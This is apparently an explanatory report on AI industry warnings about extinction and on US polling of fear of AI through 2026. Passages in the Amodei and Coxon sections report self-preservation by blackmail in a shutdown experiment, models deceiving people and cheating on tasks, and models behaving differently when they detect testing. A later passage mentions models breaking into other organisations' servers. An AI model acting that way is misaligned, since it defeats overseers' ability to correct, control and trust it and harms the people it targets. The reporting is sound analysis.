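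LeCun and Gebru were both sceptical of the warnings, but for different reasons. Gebru and her colleagues thought the warnings focused on the wrong problem, and they wanted stricter control of companies. If LeCun's argument is right, the main reason for controlling the most advanced models at all disappears. He also worked for a company that builds AI, so a suspicious reader could question his interests as easily as Altman's.

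### The turn towards opportunity

In 2024 and 2025 the mood changed, at least among politicians and executives. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, an essay about how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty if things went well. In January 2026, he wrote that "AI opportunity, not AI risk" was now driving many political decisions. He partly blamed the earlier warnings. He thought a backlash had become inevitable because, at the height of the worry in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence.

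Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept to the same cautious position while the fashionable view changed. He had reasons to tell the story this way, since it makes his company look sensible and moderate.

The warnings continued as governments grew keener on AI. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Some critics moved from asking for a six-month pause to asking for a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated September 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. It collected more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter.

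In 2025, Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The phrase could cover extinction, but also an economic collapse or a dictatorship that AI makes permanent.

### *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei gave a much fuller account of his fears in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

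Amodei feared AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who had to respond to the appearance of 50 million such geniuses somewhere in the world.

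Amodei's essay compares AI to a country of geniuses and describes five worries an adviser would have about it. The country might have hostile goals of its own. Terrorists might hire its citizens to help build weapons. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change might cause unforeseen problems. The first two dangers could lead to human extinction, but most of the dangers in the essay would not. Amodei also repeated his prediction that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

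Amodei rejected both extremes on the first worry. He thought it absurd to say there was nothing to fear, because companies already saw their models deceive people and cheat on tasks. In one experiment, Anthropic told its Claude model that it was going to be shut down, and the model sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could shut it down. Critics have called such experiments artificial because the researchers set up situations that encourage bad behaviour. Amodei replied that ordinary training might contain similar situations, which people would notice only afterwards.

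He also rejected what he called "doomerism", including the belief that disaster is inevitable. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on enough different tasks will learn to seek power in general and eventually take it from people. Amodei considered this a vague argument that its supporters had mistaken for a proof. It assumes that a system single-mindedly pursues one goal, but Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much stranger, with a range of humanlike personalities picked up from their training text.

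That strangeness kept him worried. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals. He thought any one such scenario unlikely. But he argued that if systems are intelligent, persistent and hard to control, we can see that things might end badly without knowing exactly how.

His argument about terrorism was simpler and easier to check against history. People who can make a biological weapon usually have a doctorate, a career and much to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill to make one. AI could give them that skill.

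Amodei's proposed remedies were modest compared with the dangers he described. He supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to authoritarian countries, and laws such as California's SB 53 that require AI companies to publish information about their safety practices and the problems they find. He thought stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", reasoning that if one company stopped, others would continue, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if democracies stopped.

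Amodei criticised careless competitors and politicians who denied the risks, but he thought the invention of powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. If that is right, a company that builds it can be blamed only for doing so carelessly, because it would have been built anyway. Gebru and her colleagues had rejected this view in 2023, when they wrote that the race was a set of decisions and not "a preordained path". Readers who agree with them will think Amodei's view conveniently excuses his own company, though those who share his concerns about China may think he had little choice.

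People on the more worried side also objected. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay was good in many ways and consistent with his earlier statements, but disliked the "doomerism" label and the middle position it helped Amodei claim.

### Coxon and Hubinger

During 2026, more people inside the companies began asking for the slowdown that Amodei had called untenable. In July, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By early September, Altman and Amodei were also calling for a slower pace.

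The warning that reached most people came from Jacob Coxon, who was much less senior. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quoted his accusation that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

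Coxon warned about AI that improves itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quoted his prediction of superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were too focused on beating each other. He therefore blamed the danger on competition between two companies he had worked for.

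Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported a junior researcher's best-known claim, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that many executives sounded calmer in public than in private. He can report what his colleagues say at work, though he may not be the best judge of whether AI will kill everyone.

Coxon was less critical of Anthropic's conduct than his post might suggest. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to, because companies cut corners when they are under pressure to race. He also said that models now routinely recognised when researchers were testing them, which makes it harder to tell how they will behave when they are not being tested.

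Coxon did not offer a plan. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of what people were supposed to do.

Senior colleagues then agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising systems that are hard for people to check, added that senior employees seemed to him generally more concerned than junior ones.

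### How the estimate sounded outside

Lichtenberg reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's resignation post in 2024 had received 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, received about a million. These gaps are very large for such similar messages, though views are not the same as readers.

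Lichtenberg offered two explanations. Many Americans had already turned against data centres, so the post reached an audience ready to distrust AI companies. It may also have set off an *availability cascade*, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so people repeat it more. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Sharma.

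Hubinger's number did not seem especially high to people who followed the field. Axios collected several others, including one from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Speaker | Stated chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction according to Axios, "catastrophe" according to Lichtenberg | No date reported |
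| Musk | About 20% | "Doom", without a definition | No date reported |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date reported |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", without a definition | No date reported |

Hubinger's estimate was the lowest in the table but one of the most alarming statements, because he specified both the death of everyone and a deadline. However, Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and that his estimate concerned future systems that might improve themselves.

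Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* argued that researchers can use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, while people outside the laboratory heard it as a safety warning. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company did not yet know how to make it safe.

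The two kinds of number differ because an engineer can estimate a plane's failure rate from thousands of flights, while nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences to count. Suppose one jar holds 100 balls and you know ten are black. You haven't seen inside a second jar, but after thinking about how somebody might have filled it, you also put the chance of drawing a black ball at 10%. Looking inside the jars wouldn't change your first estimate, but it could raise the second to 60% or lower it to almost zero.

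But if a black ball means that everyone dies, you have as much reason to avoid drawing from the second jar as from the first. The uncertainty is a good reason to look inside before drawing, but it doesn't make drawing safer. Outsiders may have missed how shaky Hubinger's estimate was, but they were right to find it alarming if he meant it.

Some of them also assigned blame. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation itself, and titled his response "Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people". Hubinger had made a forecast, not a threat, and had said that his employer was doing its best. But Newport, like those who thought of Boeing, was asking about the company that makes the product. Industry leaders' 2023 comparisons of AI to pandemics and nuclear war had not invited questions about the companies making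 it.

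## How many people were afraid, and of what

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told one pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In April 2023, another pollster estimated that 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Opinion changed between the two polls, but much of the difference comes from the questions they asked. Headlines use "fear" for at least four different things.

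*General concern* is how someone feels about AI overall. In late June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent said they were more concerned (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

*Belief that a harm is likely* is a forecast. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

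*Worry in daily life* is how much AI troubles people when they aren't being surveyed about it. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on them and on society. The 72% figure comes from this question.

*Salience* is how high AI ranks among a person's concerns. Pollsters usually measure it by making people choose among issues. In Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for example, voters picked the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

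One person can score high on some of the four measures and low on others. Someone who lives on a flood plain may think a flood is likely within thirty years and say she is concerned about it, yet go months without thinking about it and vote on other issues.

### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021, which makes its surveys one of the better guides to how opinion has changed. Our World in Data has pointed out that most surveys about AI cover a single point in time, and that comparable figures over many years are rare.

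| Year | All adults, more concerned | All adults, more excited | Under 30, more concerned | 65 and over, more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 59% |

Nationally, the share of adults who were more concerned rose by 14 points between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and August 2023, then barely moved for three years. The latest survey came before the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show whether they affected public concern.

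The national total held steady even though young adults became much more concerned. In 2024, adults under 30 were much less concerned than their grandparents' generation. By 2026, a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time, and the share who were more excited had fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, which helped keep the national figure flat.

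Gallup's surveys with Bentley University showed a different trend, with attitudes toward AI improving for two years and then cooling in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Young adults' attitudes soured the most. Gallup asked about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it, so its results don't contradict Pew's.

Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so the "more concerned" share can rise because people have become less excited, even if they are no more worried than before. This probably happened to some extent, since the share of adults who were more excited than concerned halved between 2021 and 2026.

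More people say they are concerned about AI when a poll asks about concern separately from excitement. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported on a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, in which 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. Pew would have counted many of them as "equally concerned and excited", a group that made up 37% of adults in June.

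Anger has grown too, and it usually involves blaming someone, which fear doesn't have to. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August 2026, half of Americans said they were worried about AI and 30% said they were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024.

### Fear of extinction

In April 2023, within weeks of the letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

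Critics suspected that earlier questions in the survey had pushed people towards that answer. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and another mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April, and the total was again 46%. For this poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the other one later, and let people say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, which 10% did.

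The order of the questions therefore made little difference. It is less clear what people meant by "concerned". YouGov also asked about eight other ways that humanity might end, and AI came fifth of the nine. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. A pandemic concerned 53% and climate change 52%. Alien invasion came last, at 25%. Few people are likely to be very worried about aliens, so some respondents probably said "somewhat concerned" to mean only that the outcome would be very bad. The 46% for AI is far higher than the figure for aliens, so at least some of it reflects real concern.

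Naming a cause may itself raise the share of people who say they are concerned. Early in the second poll, before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. The share concerned about extinction by AI was three points higher, although logically nobody should be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction by any cause. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader event it belongs to. The same thing happened with nuclear weapons, where the gap was 23 points.

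Deadlines have a much larger effect. In YouGov's second poll, 44% said that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but the question set no time limit. When Rethink Priorities set deadlines later that month, it estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When it asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

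After Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's estimate had made the news, the British firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The "almost certain" answer is ambiguous, because it could mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that there is almost certainly some danger.

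The 73% figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Thirty-eight percent of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This statement is easy to agree with, because a person can think that some future system might be a threat and still think that humanity will probably be fine.

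Another 73% figure from the same month comes from a different question. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September. In it, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, which could mean extinction, mass unemployment or a wave of fraud. In the same poll, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, but the margin of error was three points, so the change may not be real.

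CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The poll result doesn't show how many people expect AI to escape control, because people can want the government to prevent something they think is unlikely.

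### A new political divide

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Unless concern rose even more among moderates than among liberals, the national increase was less than 19 points. These figures are a better guide to the change in fear of extinction than the 27-point difference between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently.

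Much of this divide seems to be recent. In late 2024, Rutgers found that Democrats trusted AI more than Republicans did, with 56% confident that it would act in the public interest compared with 45% of Republicans. Clearer Thinking examined 16 concerns about AI using data from October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that it was developing too fast.

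These polls used different questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but they are consistent with AI becoming more partisan during 2026. Donald Trump's public opposition to slowing AI down may have contributed. The divide is still narrower than on many American issues. In the Politico poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

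### Reconciling the numbers

Four survey results seem hard to reconcile. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. The Argument found that 27% thought extinction was likely and 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Rethink Priorities found that 72% worried little or not at all.

A nurse who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity this century could honestly answer four poll questions as follows without contradicting herself. If Quinnipiac called, she would say she is somewhat concerned, because a 5% chance of everyone dying is enough to concern her. If The Argument asked whether extinction is likely, she would say no, because 5% is far below even odds. Asked for her top two issues, she would name the cost of rent and health care. If Rethink Priorities asked how much she worries about AI in her daily life, she would say "a little",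 because her shifts are long and she mostly thinks about her patients.

Suppose the three polls had questioned the same people on the same day. Since 73% were concerned about AI's threat to survival and only 27% thought extinction likely, at least 46% would have to be concerned without thinking it likely. Another poll result was that 72% worried little from day to day. Together, 73% and 72% make 145%, so at least 45% would have to be concerned about the threat while worrying little from day to day.

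The polls were up to almost three and a half years apart, which limits how well they can be compared. Rethink Priorities' survey is from April 2023, and daily worry may have grown a good deal since then. The Argument polled voters before the September warnings and Quinnipiac polled adults after them, so part of the gap between 27% and 73% may reflect a real change in opinion. The results are compatible even without such a change, but that doesn't prove opinion stayed the same.

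In YouGov's 2023 poll, the share of respondents who were concerned about extinction by AI was only two points higher than the share who called it at least somewhat likely. Either many people expected it to happen eventually, or they gave similar answers to similar-sounding questions without thinking hard about the difference. Rethink Priorities warned about the second possibility, using the term "pseudo-opinions" for answers that people make up on the spot about a subject they have barely considered.

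The Argument's poll asked the same voters about extinction and about their top issues. A quarter of them thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI, which means about 4% ranked AI without thinking extinction likely. Most of the voters who ranked AI as a top issue were therefore probably thinking of something else, such as jobs. The 2% and 4% figures are approximate because of rounding.

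Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, argued that people can expect AI to end humanity and still rank another issue higher because the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. He said opinion could move quickly once they do, and compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

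Some voters may also see no point in ranking a problem they don't think anyone can solve, or may expect extinction long after their own deaths. The poll can't distinguish between these reasons. Whatever the reason, the headline's "don't care" goes too far, because someone who ranks AI third out of 16 issues cares about it quite a lot.

### How much the wording matters

After the 2023 pause letter, YouGov tested how the wording of its poll question affected support for a pause. In its first poll, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted the leaders' fears, and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the second poll, it randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. Support was 61% with the original wording, 57% with no arguments, and 60% with arguments from both sides.

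About 330 people saw each version, and the margin of error was roughly five points, so those three results are practically the same. The difference was larger between two surveys that used identical wording, in which 69% and 61% supported a pause. YouGov asked the first group very soon after the letter appeared, when it was still in the news, but the surveys also differed in what came before the question. When Rethink Priorities offered arguments from both sides and a neutral option, support fell to 51%, with 20% neutral.

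Answer options had an even bigger effect in the later polls about slowing AI down. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on AI, found that just under two-thirds favoured immediately pausing development of advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac gave four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred that they slow down.

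Campaigners for a pause can cite a poll in which two-thirds of Americans support one, while opponents can cite a poll in which fewer than a third do. Many people who would otherwise support a pause seem to choose a moderate slowdown when a poll offers that option. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. According to Rethink Priorities, a Monmouth University poll from early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question a few months later without that phrase, and 48% expected more good while 31% expected more harm. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people picture a hostile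 machine. The samples may also explain some of the difference, because Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take surveys. It adjusted its results to match the population, but people who earn money online may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

On other questions, pollsters got similar results. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov found 71% in May, and the Associated Press and NORC found 64% in October. The share who thought it was moving too slowly was never above 8%. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and people chose safety by 73% to 23%. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported a similar question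 from Quinnipiac's September survey, where safety won by 81% to 14%. It is safe to conclude that most Americans found the pace too fast and put safety ahead of winning a race, but it is much less clear how many believed that AI would kill everyone.

### What people expected to lose

Job loss is the most widely expected harm from AI, or close to it. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Opinion changed most among adults under 30. In 2024, 61% of them expected fewer jobs, a smaller share than among people aged 30 to 64. By 2026, 73% did, about the same share as in that older group. The question was about the country as a whole, so the 71% did not necessarily fear for their own jobs.

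Just as many people expected to lose privacy. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would become more secure. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March 2026, covered technology in general. In that survey, 84% were at least somewhat concerned about its effects on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. About half as many, 41%, were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

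Quinnipiac asked whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33% chose autonomous agents. Respondents had to pick one, so anyone who feared both but was slightly more afraid of human misuse counted towards the 52%. The 33% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans fear autonomous AI. When CBS News asked about AI acting on its own to harm people, most said they were worried.

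In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65% of respondents opposed having an AI data centre, a building full of computers that run AI systems, in their own community. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. People could raise either objection without an opinion about superintelligence or chatbots, just as they might object to an aluminium smelter that raised their electricity bills.

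The share of respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in education also rose, from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

People were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them. In February, 40% told Pew that AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Sixteen percent expected a positive effect on society, and 23% expected one for themselves. This would make sense if many people thought AI would put others out of work, or spread lies that would fool others, but expected to be fine themselves.

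### Reasons in people's own words

Polls often make people choose between fears that they may hold at the same time. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about job losses, including his own. He pictured driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people related to it. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," he added.

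Theusch went from his livelihood to the end of the world to his own helplessness within a few sentences. A poll question about jobs would have recorded only the first of these, and one about extinction perhaps only the second. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) made the same criticism of ordinary polls, arguing that multiple-choice questions hide people's contradictions and mixed feelings. The consultancy therefore asked 1,087 adults to record spoken answers for its own survey.

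Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, tried to explain why people reach such different views of AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 people who worked professionally with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that people struggled to keep up with new information, to talk about AI with colleagues and family, to decide who was responsible for its effects, and to weigh competing goals. To cope, people adopted frames, or ready-made ways of understanding AI, and then argued over which frame was right.

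Anthis and colleagues identified three main arguments. The first, about method, was whether engineers design AI from the top down or AI emerges as they train ever larger systems. The second, about mind, ranged from views of AI as a passive tool to views of it as a humanlike "digital mind." The third, about morality, was mainly whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

The argument about mind may help explain Quinnipiac's split between misuse and autonomous AI. People who think of AI as a tool will naturally fear whoever controls it, such as criminals, employers or governments, while those who think of it as a kind of mind can also fear what it might do by itself. This is an inference from the framework, because the interviewees were professionals and Anthis and colleagues did not ask the public which fear followed from which view.

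### Who people trusted

Most Americans had little trust in AI companies or their leaders. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Pew had found in February that about six in ten lacked confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

In the Pew survey, 67% also had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Yet 59% in the Rutgers survey said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, and 86% in Quinnipiac's said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. The word "independent" may have increased support for those standards. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the top three choices to decide how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulators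 and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies.

Some people apparently distrusted AI leaders but thought their warnings were sincere. Public First asked about leaders who warned that AI could ultimately kill humanity. About half of respondents said the leaders genuinely believed it, and 26% said they were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important. In a separate sample, 74% distrusted the leaders. If the two samples were alike, at least about a quarter of people held both views. This is reasonable, since someone can believe a leader is honest about a danger without trusting that leader to handle it.

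Respondents chose "sincere" over "marketing" by about two to one. This shows how they read the warnings, but it is poor evidence that the warnings were sincere, because most respondents had never met an AI executive and had no special way of knowing what one believed.

### More use, no less fear

Fear of AI has not obviously declined as people have got used to it, as often happens with new technologies. The share of US adults who used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew, though a change in the question makes the comparison rough. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Over those years, Pew's measure of concern stayed at about half of adults and rose among the young, who use AI the most.

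Surveys give mixed evidence on whether frequent users of AI are less worried about it. In August 2026, Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, nearly the same as the 50% of all respondents. An Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 people in February and March found that 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Heavy use might reassure people, or people who dislike AI might avoid it.

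The pattern was reversed for extinction in 2023, when YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age probably explains part of this, since people under 30 were twice as likely as people over 65 to be concerned and are also more likely to use AI. Frequent users may also have read more about AI, including the warnings.

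In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that people who called themselves very liberal were more likely than those who called themselves very conservative to have tried AI (71% to 61%), but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%).

Users mostly found chatbots helpful. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said that they hurt it. Finding AI useful doesn't give people a reason to stop worrying about jobs, and it may give them a new reason to worry. If an accountant finds that a chatbot can do half her work in an afternoon, it saves her time, but her employer could also find out how much of her work it can do.

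### The public and the specialists

Working in technology seems to make little difference to how concerned people are about extinction. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents. But the industry includes salespeople and support staff as well as people who train AI models, so this is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

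Specialists' estimates are hard to compare with the polls because specialists usually give probabilities, while polls usually offer words such as "likely." Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, alarmed people around the world with his estimate of more than 10% within ten years. If The Argument had asked him whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, he might well have said no, since an event with a 10% or 15% chance is unlikely in the ordinary sense. That would have put him among the 73% of voters who did not call extinction likely. Taken literally, the other 27% were more pessimistic than he was, although nearly all of them ranked other issues higher and he had made the problem his career.

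These polls covered only the United States, so they do not show how people elsewhere felt about AI. Pew's 25-country survey in 2025 suggested that Americans had also heard more about AI than people in many other places.

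## Whether the warnings changed what people worried about

Industry leaders' warnings and public concern about AI both grew after ChatGPT's launch, but that does not by itself show that one caused the other. People have claimed both that the warnings made the public afraid and that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. Either claim could be true without the other. A warning might make people worry more about everything AI does, or it might have little effect on most of the public and still change what lawmakers spend their time on.

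### Why a trend is not enough

According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Neri and Cozman argued in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, that experts' public statements can make people more aware of existential risks, meaning extinction and other permanent disasters for humanity. They thought this awareness might come more from what experts said than from actual incidents.

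The polls fit that idea, but they also fit other explanations. Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that included the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the Statement on AI Risk. In the same months, tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT, popular news sites published far more about AI, and technology companies laid off staff, any of which could have worried people.

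Polls that asked the same question a few days before and after a warning, when little else had changed, would be stronger evidence. No such polls seem to exist for the 2023 warnings. Reuters/Ipsos came closest in 2026, when it polled in August and September, before and after Coxon's resignation, but the small rise it found in negative views of AI could have been chance.

The Existential Risk Observatory is a group that wants more people to know about the danger of human extinction. Without mentioning AI, it asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, then counts how many name AI, robots or computers. In *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it reported that the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026.

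Hinton's departure and the Statement on AI Risk both fell between the second and third of these surveys, when the share rose by only three points. With samples of about 300 people, that could be chance. The steepest rise came in 2026, when models broke into other organisations' servers and AI companies' staff issued new warnings. The group attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents, along with the media attention they received, but its data can't separate these causes.

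Using AI probably doesn't explain much of the fear. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, in which trying generative AI did not make people feel more at risk and made them more positive about the technology. But one session can't show how people feel after months of watching a chatbot do part of their job.

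### What happens when people read or hear a warning

Researchers have run several experiments to isolate the effect of a warning. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven groups of 50 Americans a real news article or video about AI and extinction. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that average concern rose in every group. On a scale from 0 to 10, the increase ranged from 0.7 points for a Fox News video to 1.5 points for items from *The Economist* and CNN.

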